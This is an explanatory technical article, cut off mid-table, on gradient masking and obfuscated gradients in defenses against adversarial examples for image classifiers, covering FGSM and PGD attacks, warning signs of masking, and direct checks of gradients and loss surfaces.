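# Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients in defenses against adversarial examples

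## How gradient-based attacks work and what it means to mask a gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which adding an imperceptible pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned to it. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which they usually test by attacking the defended model and counting the inputs that it still classifies correctly.

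Most of these attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes with each pixel. A defense can therefore score well either by leaving no adversarial examples within the limit or by making the gradient useless to the attacks, so that they miss the adversarial examples that remain. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and it has produced many robustness figures that later proved far too high.

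### The classifier, the limit and the attacker

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score $z_i$ for each class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 0 and −1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model predicts the first class. The cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$, measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

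Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it. Both get their gradients from backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to the input and multiplies together the derivatives of the steps in between. If any one of these derivatives is zero, the product is zero.

A perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an input, and a norm defines how that change is measured. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Budgets differ a great deal between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly tested defenses at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten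 digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25, reasoning that each pixel is in effect either ink or blank. Robustness figures can't be compared unless their norms and budgets are stated.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the full details of the defense, but cannot predict random draws the defense makes at test time. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which are sometimes just the predicted class.

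### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Suppose the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the input. Over short distances the loss is roughly linear, so

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in just this way:

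$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack uses the sign of each gradient component but not its magnitude. Implementations then clip the result to the range of valid pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

FGSM finds the worst possible change exactly for logistic regression, which applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The linear approximation is only rough for a deep network, but a maxout network, a type of deep network common at the time, still misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples at the same ε.

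Knowing the gradient's direction makes an attack much stronger. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST image), with every weight of magnitude $m$, moving each pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by 0.25 × 784 × $m$, or 196$m$. If each pixel instead moves by 0.25 up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.25 × √784 × $m$, or 7$m$. The first attack therefore has 28 times the effect with the same size of change to each pixel. If an attacker loses the gradient and has no substitute for it, the attack weakens towards the effect of random changes, which is why a spoiled gradient can look so much like robustness.

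Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, usually well below ε, and $\Pi$ brings the point back into the allowed region after each step. Under an L-infinity limit, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Many versions start from a random point in the region. PGD recomputes the gradient at every new point, so it can follow a curved loss surface, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. Athalye and colleagues ran gradient descent until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. More iterations don't help if the gradient is zero or wrong at every point PGD reaches.

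### Training against the attack

The most direct defense is to train on adversarial examples. In its general form, adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize the worst loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker maximizes the loss on each training input, and the defender minimizes the average of those maximum losses over the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version that gave equal weight to the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM example. Their network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead, with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, left the error at 86.2%. Madry and colleagues (2018) later used PGD for the inner problem, and their version became standard.

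Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack and lowers the loss only at the points that attack finds. Training can achieve this by making the network classify the whole neighborhood of each input correctly, or by shaping the loss surface so that the attack finds only harmless points. The exact formula rules out the second outcome, but the approximation allows it, so training can produce gradient masking that nobody designed.

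### Why accuracy under attack is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has altered them. What a user wants is the share for which the model is correct at every point within the budget. The attack's output is just one of those points. Any input that counts as safe in the strict sense therefore also counts as safe in the reported sense, while the reverse can fail:

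$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack } A \quad \text{for every attack } A$$

A weaker attack can only raise the right-hand side. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the same point in terms of distance. A successful attack gives an upper bound on how large a change the model can withstand, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

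The 2014 experiment already contains an example. The adversarially trained network had an error of 17.9% on FGSM examples computed on itself, which means an accuracy of 82.1% under that attack. But Goodfellow and colleagues also tested it on FGSM examples computed on a network without adversarial training. The error was then 19.6%, so true robust accuracy was at most 80.4%. The difference is small, but it is odd that examples computed on another network did more damage than examples computed on the network under attack. An attacker who tried both would cause an error between 19.6% and 37.5%, depending on how much the two sets of failures overlap, and stronger attacks could raise it further.

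Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one working attack to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

The term "gradient masking" comes from a paper on black-box attacks that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues released under several titles. They first described the attack, which queries a classifier for labels, in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles* (2016). In later versions, which led to the 2017 publication *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, they used the term for a category of defenses that their attack evaded. They defined a defense as masking gradients when the resulting model "does not have useful gradients" for building adversarial examples.

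Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, trace the term "gradient masking" to defenses that shrink the model's derivatives during training, so that tiny changes to an input barely change the output. The model is then almost flat around each training point, which leaves an attacker almost no gradient to follow. Goodfellow later used the term for any defense that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless, including when it is small, points the wrong way or is too noisy. He also included a badly conditioned Hessian, which means the loss surface curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, so the slope at a point is a poor guide to the loss a short step away. The wider sense is more practical, because a large gradient that points the wrong way defeats FGSM as thoroughly as a zero gradient does.

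Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for a special case, in which the design of the defense necessarily causes the masking. They set it apart from cases where a model learns during training to give misleading gradients. Obfuscated gradients come in three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defense contains a non-differentiable step or suffers from numerical error.
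- Stochastic gradients change from one call to the next, because the defense makes random choices at test time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use, often because the defense runs a very deep or repeated computation.

The distinction is useful because when the cause is part of a defense's design, an attacker can find it by reading the design and then work around it. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

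### A worked example: rounding

A classifier with a single input $x$ shows the whole mechanism. It first rounds $x$ to the nearest 0.1, giving $h(x)$. It then answers class B if $h(x)$ is 0.5 or more, and class A otherwise. Let its loss for an input whose correct class is A be

$$L(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{20(h(x) - 0.5)}\big)$$

If $x = 0.42$ and ε = 0.1, the attacker may choose any value from 0.32 to 0.52. The correct class is A throughout that range.

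At 0.42 the rounded value is 0.4 and the loss is about 0.127. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $x$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ multiplied by the slope of $h$ with respect to $x$. The first factor is about 2.4, and the second is zero because every value between 0.35 and 0.45 rounds to 0.4. The product is zero, and so is its sign, so FGSM returns 0.42 unchanged. PGD started at 0.42 stays there however many steps it takes. An evaluation with either attack would count this input as robust.

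Yet 0.52 is within the budget. It rounds to 0.5, and the classifier outputs B. Every value from 0.45 to 0.52 gives the same result, and these values make up 35% of the allowed range.

The gradient is also zero at $x = 0.22$, another input of class A, and the same attacks fail there in the same way. But nothing in the allowed range, from 0.12 to 0.32, rounds to more than 0.3, so the classifier is right everywhere in it. A zero gradient therefore proves neither masking nor safety. Masking also requires that adversarial examples still exist.

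The example is a coarse version of one by Goodfellow, who placed a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The staircase has 255 steps between 0 and 1, so it only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, the precision of a standard image file. The network still works and is as easy to fool as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Some proposed defenses do much the same on purpose. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of bit-depth reduction, which puts a staircase in front of the model by storing each pixel with fewer brightness levels.

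### Removing adversarial examples or hiding the way to them

For a given input, the adversarial examples are the points within the perturbation budget that the model labels incorrectly. This set depends only on the model's labels, so a defense can remove adversarial examples only by correcting the labels at those points. Masking gradients leaves the labels wrong and only takes away one method of finding the examples.

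A thought experiment in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the second kind. Suppose a classifier stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is gone. But the model still labels as "cat" every image it previously mistook for a cat.

If there are misclassified inputs within the attacker's range, the attacker can use any direction that leads to one, whatever its source. In the rounding example, a white-box attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the slope. At 0.42 the unrounded loss has a slope of about 3.4, so FGSM increases the input to 0.52, which the real classifier, with rounding, labels as class B. With one input the attacker could also try both ends of the range, but for an MNIST image there are 2^784 corresponding corners,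 too many to try, so the direction from the unrounded loss is useful.

A black-box attacker can also use another model's gradient by querying the defended model for labels, training an ordinary smooth network (a substitute) to imitate it, and running FGSM on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image and so has no usable gradient. The classifier misclassified 27.3% of the resulting examples at ε = 0.25 and 56.7% at ε = 0.5. To explain why this works, they pointed to MNIST, where the signs of the gradients in their substitute networks correlated strongly with those in the target network, especially at the pixels that matter for recognizing the digit.

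The survey by Papernot and colleagues concludes that, in general, an attacker can use a substitute model to evade a defense that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. This is slightly too strong for any single attempt. At ε = 0.25, nearly three quarters of the examples failed against the nearest-neighbor classifier, and attacking a masked model requires more queries and effort. But the inputs for which the attack failed may still be vulnerable, because a substitute attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness.

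Real defenses can mix the two effects, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. The mixture matters most in adversarial training. OpenAI reported in 2017 that adversarial training accidentally masked gradients, as did defensive distillation, which trains a model on another model's output probabilities. The evidence was that examples built on other models often succeeded where direct attacks failed. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined Madry and colleagues' PGD version of adversarial training and concluded that it did not cause obfuscated gradients. Their attacks fooled the model on some inputs, but never often enough to contradict the accuracy its designers had claimed.

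## Five warning signs in the attack results

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in attack results that suggest a defense is masking gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
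- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would not produce these patterns, except that its success rate could stay level over a small increase in the budget. Each pattern therefore suggests that the attack missed adversarial examples, but not why. The gradient may be useless, or the attack may have used a bad step size. Either way, the reported robustness is too high. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, and some defenses that show none of the five signs still mask their gradients.

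### Single-step attacks beat iterative ones

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. An attacker with many steps can take that one first, keep the result where it succeeds, and continue only where it fails. PGD should therefore fool the model on every image where FGSM does, and usually on many more. If PGD does worse, it has probably become stuck. The loss may rise slightly near the image, dip, and then rise much higher further out. Small steps then stop at the first peak, while one large step passes over it.

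For the test, both attacks need the same images, norm and budget, and PGD needs enough iterations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 usually need up to 100 or 1,000 iterations, with steps of one brightness level. They recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate still rises. They also recommend random starting points, and note that at least 10 have worked well in earlier research.

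A bad step size is the easiest way to get this sign by accident. PGD with $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ can't move a pixel by more than $T\alpha$. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole allowed range, so a safe setting has

$$T\alpha \ge 2\varepsilon$$

Ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of a budget of 0.031. FGSM uses the full budget, so it may well succeed more often even if the gradient is good. Steps that are too large make pixels jump back and forth between the edges of the allowed range. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each iteration for a single image. The attack's objective should improve at almost every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step may help.

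A tiny increase in a defense's score when the attack runs for more steps means little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared many defenses under 20 and 100 steps of PGD. One defense scored 20.56% after 20 steps and 20.63% after 100, a difference that random starting points could easily cause.

### Black-box attacks beat white-box ones

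A white-box attacker can use any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. But real evaluations compare particular attacks, such as PGD and a transfer attack, and PGD isn't guaranteed to be the stronger of the two. It should be stronger if the gradient is informative, and the comparison is meant to test whether it is.

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides an example. They trained networks with random weights and added penalties that spread the output's sensitivity over all the pixels. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, one version scored 94.0% under PGD, a white-box attack, but only 54.3% on precomputed black-box examples from a public repository. They inferred that the penalties were obfuscating gradients. Adding precomputed adversarial examples to the training data raised black-box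 accuracy to 89.9%. They describe this as on par with the white-box result, but accuracy under PGD was 95.8%, so the black-box examples were still the stronger attack by about six points.

The comparison works best image by image, because two attacks can each fool 40% of the images but not the same ones. Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-free attacks to succeed on very few images where gradient-based attacks fail, and they advise looking for something those images have in common. Before attributing the failures to masked gradients, an evaluator should also check that the black-box examples stay within the perturbation budget, that both attacks used the same images, and that PGD ran for long enough.

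A black-box attack that does worse than PGD is only weak evidence against gradient masking. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, neither of which uses gradients. The paper takes the similarity to its gradient-based results as a sign of genuine robustness. But the attacks used at most 5,000 and 3,000 queries, and Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000.

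*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, and the paper concludes that these models do not mask gradients. The exception was Laplace RFC, which the paper says does mask them. The result for Laplace RFC is more informative than the others because most of the SPSA runs used only 16 samples per estimate, which is few for images with hundreds of pixels.

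### Unbounded attacks fall short of 100%

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 1 is enough to do this. Accuracy must then fall to zero unless the model gives every image the same label.

A budget of 0.5 is enough for a nearly as strong conclusion. Every pixel value $x_i$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

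$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

so the attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey picture. The model gives that picture a single label, which is correct only for the images that came from that class. If $\pi_c$ is the share of test images in class $c$, then

$$\text{true robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = 0.5 \;\le\; \max_c \pi_c$$

With ten classes of equal size, the limit is 10%, the same as guessing. Randomness in the defense doesn't raise this limit, because the label for the grey picture may vary but can't depend on the original picture, so it is still right one time in ten on average. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% has failed to find an adversarial example that anyone could construct without looking at the model.

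Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for the L2 norm. The median distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so any higher median reported for a defense must be wrong. On some datasets, accuracy should be very low well before such limits. An L-infinity change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, but people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

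To run the test, an evaluator can repeatedly double the budget from 8/255 to 128/255 (just above 0.5), and then try 1. The step size has to grow with the budget. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 40/255, or about 0.16, so such an attack can't turn a black or white pixel grey at any budget.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used this test on defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under 400 steps of PGD with a high budget, every model failed except the one using the Hyperprior compressor, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking. It also argues that if a model fails at high budgets, its robustness at low ones is more likely to be real, since the budget only changes the size of the region the attack searches. But this is limited evidence, because a model's loss may be flat only close to its training images, and a high budget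 lets PGD start far enough away to find a useful gradient.

### Random sampling finds what gradient attacks miss

The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so random search should be a poor attack. If random sampling succeeds on an image where PGD failed, adversarial examples fill a noticeable part of the allowed region, but PGD didn't find them.

If a share $p$ of the region is adversarial, the chance that $N$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. In the rounding example $p$ was 0.35, so ten samples would find an adversarial example about 99% of the time, while PGD started at the original input would never find one. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 samples or more. Even if the adversarial share were only 3 in 100,000, 100,000 samples would all miss it only about 5% of the time.

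Carlini and colleagues describe a more efficient version that starts with samples far from the original image and, after each success, samples only closer points. They recommend using about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand samples for each.

A random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion. Random search can also produce false alarms, so the evaluator has to leave out images that the model misclassifies before any attack and check that the samples stay within the budget. If the defense is random, 100,000 tries may produce a wrong label by chance, so the evaluator also has to classify any apparent adversarial example several more times.

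### A larger budget does not raise success

Every perturbation that fits within a budget of 0.03 also fits within 0.06, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. It may stay level for a while, but a much larger budget should produce a much higher attack success rate.

Plotting accuracy against ε is the clearest check. The curve should start at the model's clean accuracy, never rise, reach chance or lower by ε = 0.5, and reach zero by ε = 1. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances. An attack with a fixed budget needs a separate run for each ε. Carlini and colleagues suggest saving time with a binary search for each image's smallest successful budget, but this assumes that success never falls as the budget grows, so it can hide cases where it does.

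Bender and colleagues report a suspiciously flat accuracy curve on CIFAR-10. Their best model had a clean accuracy of 86.3%. Under PGD it scored 73.2%, 73.1%, 73.0% and 73.0% at budgets of 0.015, 0.035, 0.055 and 0.07. Two adversarially trained networks that they quote for comparison fell to 10.3% and 18.6% at the largest budget. More than quadrupling the budget lowered their own model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is hard to explain unless PGD was failing. Bender and colleagues nevertheless saw no sign of obfuscated gradients, because black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones.

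Step size might partly explain this. The paper's main CIFAR-10 test used 40 steps of 0.001, which can't move a pixel by more than 0.04. If the comparison used the same settings, the two largest budgets would give the same result. But that wouldn't explain why accuracy barely changed between budgets of 0.015 and 0.035.

The limits of floating-point arithmetic can also produce this sign. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on voting and adversarial machine learning, reports that attack success did not rise steadily with the budget for a network called VGG-16, and traces the gradient problems to those limits.

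Some evaluations make a rising curve impossible. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) reused the strongest attack found at any smaller budget when testing larger ones. This gives a better final figure, since the smaller perturbation is still allowed. But it also means the loss can't fall as the budget grows, even if PGD fails completely at the larger budget. An evaluator who wants to diagnose the attack should first run it separately at each budget.

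Another recent habit is to reduce the curve to one number. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses the average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum:

$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The index is useful for ranking models, but it discards the shape of the curve. A curve that falls steadily from 100% to zero and one that stays at 50% both have an index of 0.5, although the flat curve should worry a reader far more.

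### Reading a results table

The following figures are invented. They describe a defense tested on ten equally common classes, with pixels between 0 and 1.

| Attack | L-infinity budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 92% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 55% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 63% |
| Transfer attack | 8/255 | 48% |
| PGD | 0.5 | 38% |

A paper might present this as 63% robust accuracy under PGD. But FGSM leaves only 55%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 8% of the images. The transfer attack, which also beats FGSM, leaves 48% and raises that share to at least 15%. At a budget of 0.5, the grey picture alone limits accuracy to 10%, so PGD failed on at least 28% of the images even though adversarial examples existed for them.

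Accuracy falls from 63% to 38% at the larger budget, as expected, but two budgets are too few to show whether it levels off or rises in between. The table has no results for random search, so that warning sign remains untested.

True robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 48%, and it could be as low as zero if the three attacks fooled different images.

None of this proves gradient masking, because poor attack settings might also produce all three contradictions. For example, if PGD took 20 steps of ε/40, it could use only half of either budget. Rerunning it with, say, 100 steps of ε/10 and ten random starts would test this explanation. If accuracy then drops below 48% at the small budget and to 10% or less at 0.5, the settings probably caused the contradictions. If the contradictions remain, the gradient becomes the most likely cause.

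### The 2019 guide and current practice

The guide by Carlini and colleagues includes several checks on the attack itself. One is to remove the defense, keep any other changes to the model, and attack the result. If the attack still fails, those other changes may be breaking it. For a randomized defense, the evaluator can fix the random draw and confirm that the attack succeeds without the randomness. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on a model known to be weak. Final results should count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.

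Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense might pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest defenses, including Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not pass them all.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report a few of these tests under a heading such as "gradient masking", but the depth varies. Friedewald and colleagues studied a simulated quantum classifier for detecting false data in power grids. They compared PGD with SPSA and random noise and tried a larger budget, but ran these checks on only one example per condition. This could reveal a gross failure but not one that affects a minority of inputs.

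Gonçalves and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on their defense, which rescales a network's internal activations. In an appendix, they checked it for obfuscated gradients using the 2018 criteria. On CIFAR-10, their main model scored 62.43% under FGSM, 58.66% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.01% under 100 steps, falling as expected as the attacks got stronger. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, accuracy fell to 47.28%. The same network without the defense scored 47.51% under 100 steps of PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The defense therefore added 9.5 points under 100 steps of PGD but only 3 under AutoAttack, so judging it by PGD alone would overestimate its benefit about threefold.

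## Measuring the gradient and the loss surface directly

Measuring the gradient directly often shows whether a warning sign came from masking or from poor attack settings, and it takes far less computation than running a strong attack.

### Zero gradients and gradient size

The simplest check is to compute the gradient of the attack's loss for a sample of images and count the images whose gradient is exactly zero in every component, as in the rounding example. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) test ten images and stop to fix the evaluation if even one has a zero gradient or causes an error. Their copy of defensive distillation failed this check. Its accuracy on MNIST was 95% under PGD, but 1% when the attack used the logits instead of the softmax output.

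Tiny but nonzero gradients matter less to FGSM and PGD, but they can make an attack fail if it uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defense that had 77% accuracy against such an attack, whose steps were too small to make progress. When they used the gradient's sign and ran 100 iterations instead of 50, accuracy fell to 1%.

An evaluator should report the median gradient norm along with low and high percentiles, because a mean can hide a group of images with almost no gradient. The evaluator should also compare the norms with those of another model. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Carlos Gomes found a mean norm of 0.020 for a network trained on PGD examples and 0.742 for a network whose gradients were masked by training on FGSM examples with a larger budget. But undefended networks ranged from 0.068 to 0.254, so a large norm alone doesn't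 show that a model's gradients are masked.

### Repeated calls

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) measures how random a defense's gradient is by computing it ten times for the same image and taking the cosine similarity of each pair of gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It then repeats the test with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

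The two results are related. Suppose each call returns a fixed gradient $\mu$ plus independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. For an image with many pixels, two separate averages of $K$ calls have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K}$$

If gradients from single calls have a similarity of 0.1, averages of 10 calls reach about 0.53 and averages of 100 reach 0.92. This helps estimate roughly how many calls an attack needs, but it doesn't show that the averaged gradient leads to an adversarial example.

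*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) presents a defense that sends each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random and trained to have conflicting gradients. On the image classifier ViT-B/16, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 57.6% when the attack averaged gradients over 5 random draws per step, 44.4% with 10 draws and 38.6% with 20. The paper's main tests used 5 draws, so they overestimated this model's robustness by at least 18 points. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could also compute all four gradients and average them exactly.

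### Checking the gradient against a measured slope

Backpropagation can return a wrong gradient without any error message. To check it, an evaluator picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and compares the slope that the gradient predicts with the slope between two nearby points:

$$\Delta_v = \left| v \cdot \nabla_x L(x) - \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \right|$$

For a random defense, both points need the same random draw.

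The step $\eta$ has to be small enough for the loss to look straight, but large enough to keep rounding error from swamping the difference. For a smooth loss, the error in the measured slope is roughly

$$\frac{\eta^2}{6}\,|L'''| + \frac{u\,|L|}{\eta}$$

where $L'''$ is the third derivative along $v$ and $u$ is the relative rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. If $|L|$ and $|L'''|$ are both near 1, the best step is about 0.006. Real networks accumulate more rounding error, so it is safer to try several steps and look for a range in which the slope barely changes.

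Larger steps are also worth trying, as the earlier rounding example shows. At $x = 0.42$ the gradient is zero. With $\eta = 0.01$ the measured slope is also zero, because 0.41 and 0.43 both round to 0.4. The gradient therefore passes the check, and it is correct at that point, but it is useless to the attacker. With $\eta = 0.1$, the size of the budget, the measured slope is about 3.4.

Guesmi and Shafique measured the gradient norm of their own defense on ViT-B/16. The median was 1.67, and 90% of the values lay between 0.44 and 5.72. They then compared slopes along ten random directions per image, with steps of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence that the gradients were informative.

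Those mismatches are small only in absolute terms. In an image with $d$ values, the slope along a random direction is typically about $\|\nabla_x L\|/\sqrt{d}$. For the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, $d$ is 150,528, so a gradient of norm 1.67 gives a median slope of about 0.003. The errors were therefore at least as large as the slopes, and a gradient of zero might have matched the measurements just as well. Computing the relative error would have exposed this, as would testing along the gradient's own direction, where the slope should equal the norm of 1.67.

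The check also used a stand-in gradient that ignored the filters. This is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defense in the forward pass but differentiates a substitute in the backward pass. The stand-in may explain some of the mismatch, but it means the check didn't test the defense's own gradient.

### Plotting the loss surface

A loss-surface plot shows what happens further from the image. The evaluator chooses two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and plots

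$$L(x + \alpha d_1 + \beta d_2)$$

over a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) points $d_1$ towards an adversarial example and chooses $d_2$ at random, perpendicular to it. The defense's surface was full of spikes and local minima. Averaging over the defense's randomness revealed a more stable overall shape, with small spikes remaining.

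A jagged surface like this means the gradient changes too quickly to guide an attack. If averaging smooths the surface, randomness is a likely cause. Flat steps suggest rounding or another non-differentiable operation. A surface that is flat everywhere is ambiguous, because a robust model can produce one too.

The plot depends heavily on the choice of $d_1$. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) uses the worst perturbation found by 40 steps of PGD, and plots the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so values below zero mean misclassification. This choice is sensible if PGD works, but if PGD has failed, the plot may miss the adversarial examples too, and a direction from a transfer attack would reveal more.

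The scale of a loss plot matters too. The DRIFT plot is smooth and almost flat, but it extends only 3/255 along each of two random directions. If both directions have length 1, as the paper's description implies, an attack that changes every pixel by 4/255 travels about 500 times as far. Almost any differentiable function looks flat over the short distance plotted.

Plotting the loss surface around a few images isn't enough to show whether a model's surface is generally smooth. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that even standard adversarial training on MNIST gives a clean surface for most digits but not all. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues compare surfaces by the standard deviation of the loss, which was 0.054 for a plain classifier and 0.334 and 0.316 for two versions of a compression defense. But a steep, perfectly smooth slope would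 also have a high standard deviation, so this number alone can't show that a surface is rough.

### Linearization error and related metrics

Linearization error measures how far a model departs from the linear approximation behind FGSM. If $l(x)$ is the logit of the predicted class and $x' = x + \delta$ is a perturbed image, Gomes defines it as the average of

$$\frac{\left|\, l(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x l(x) - l(x') \,\right|}{|\,l(x')\,|}$$

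The numerator measures how far the linear prediction is from the true logit. The denominator makes this error relative, but it also lets a few logits near zero dominate the average.

Gomes tested this metric and four others on 25 CIFAR-10 models. Besides the gradient norm, they were:

- the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of an image;
- PGD collinearity, the average cosine similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive iterations;
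- "robustness information", which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary found by an attack called DeepFool.

Gomes first used attack results to identify models that masked their gradients. The main sign was a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. Some of the results, all at 8/255, were:

| Model | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Linearization error | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
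|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43% | 0% | 3.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Trained on PGD examples, 8/255 | 35% | 27.5% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
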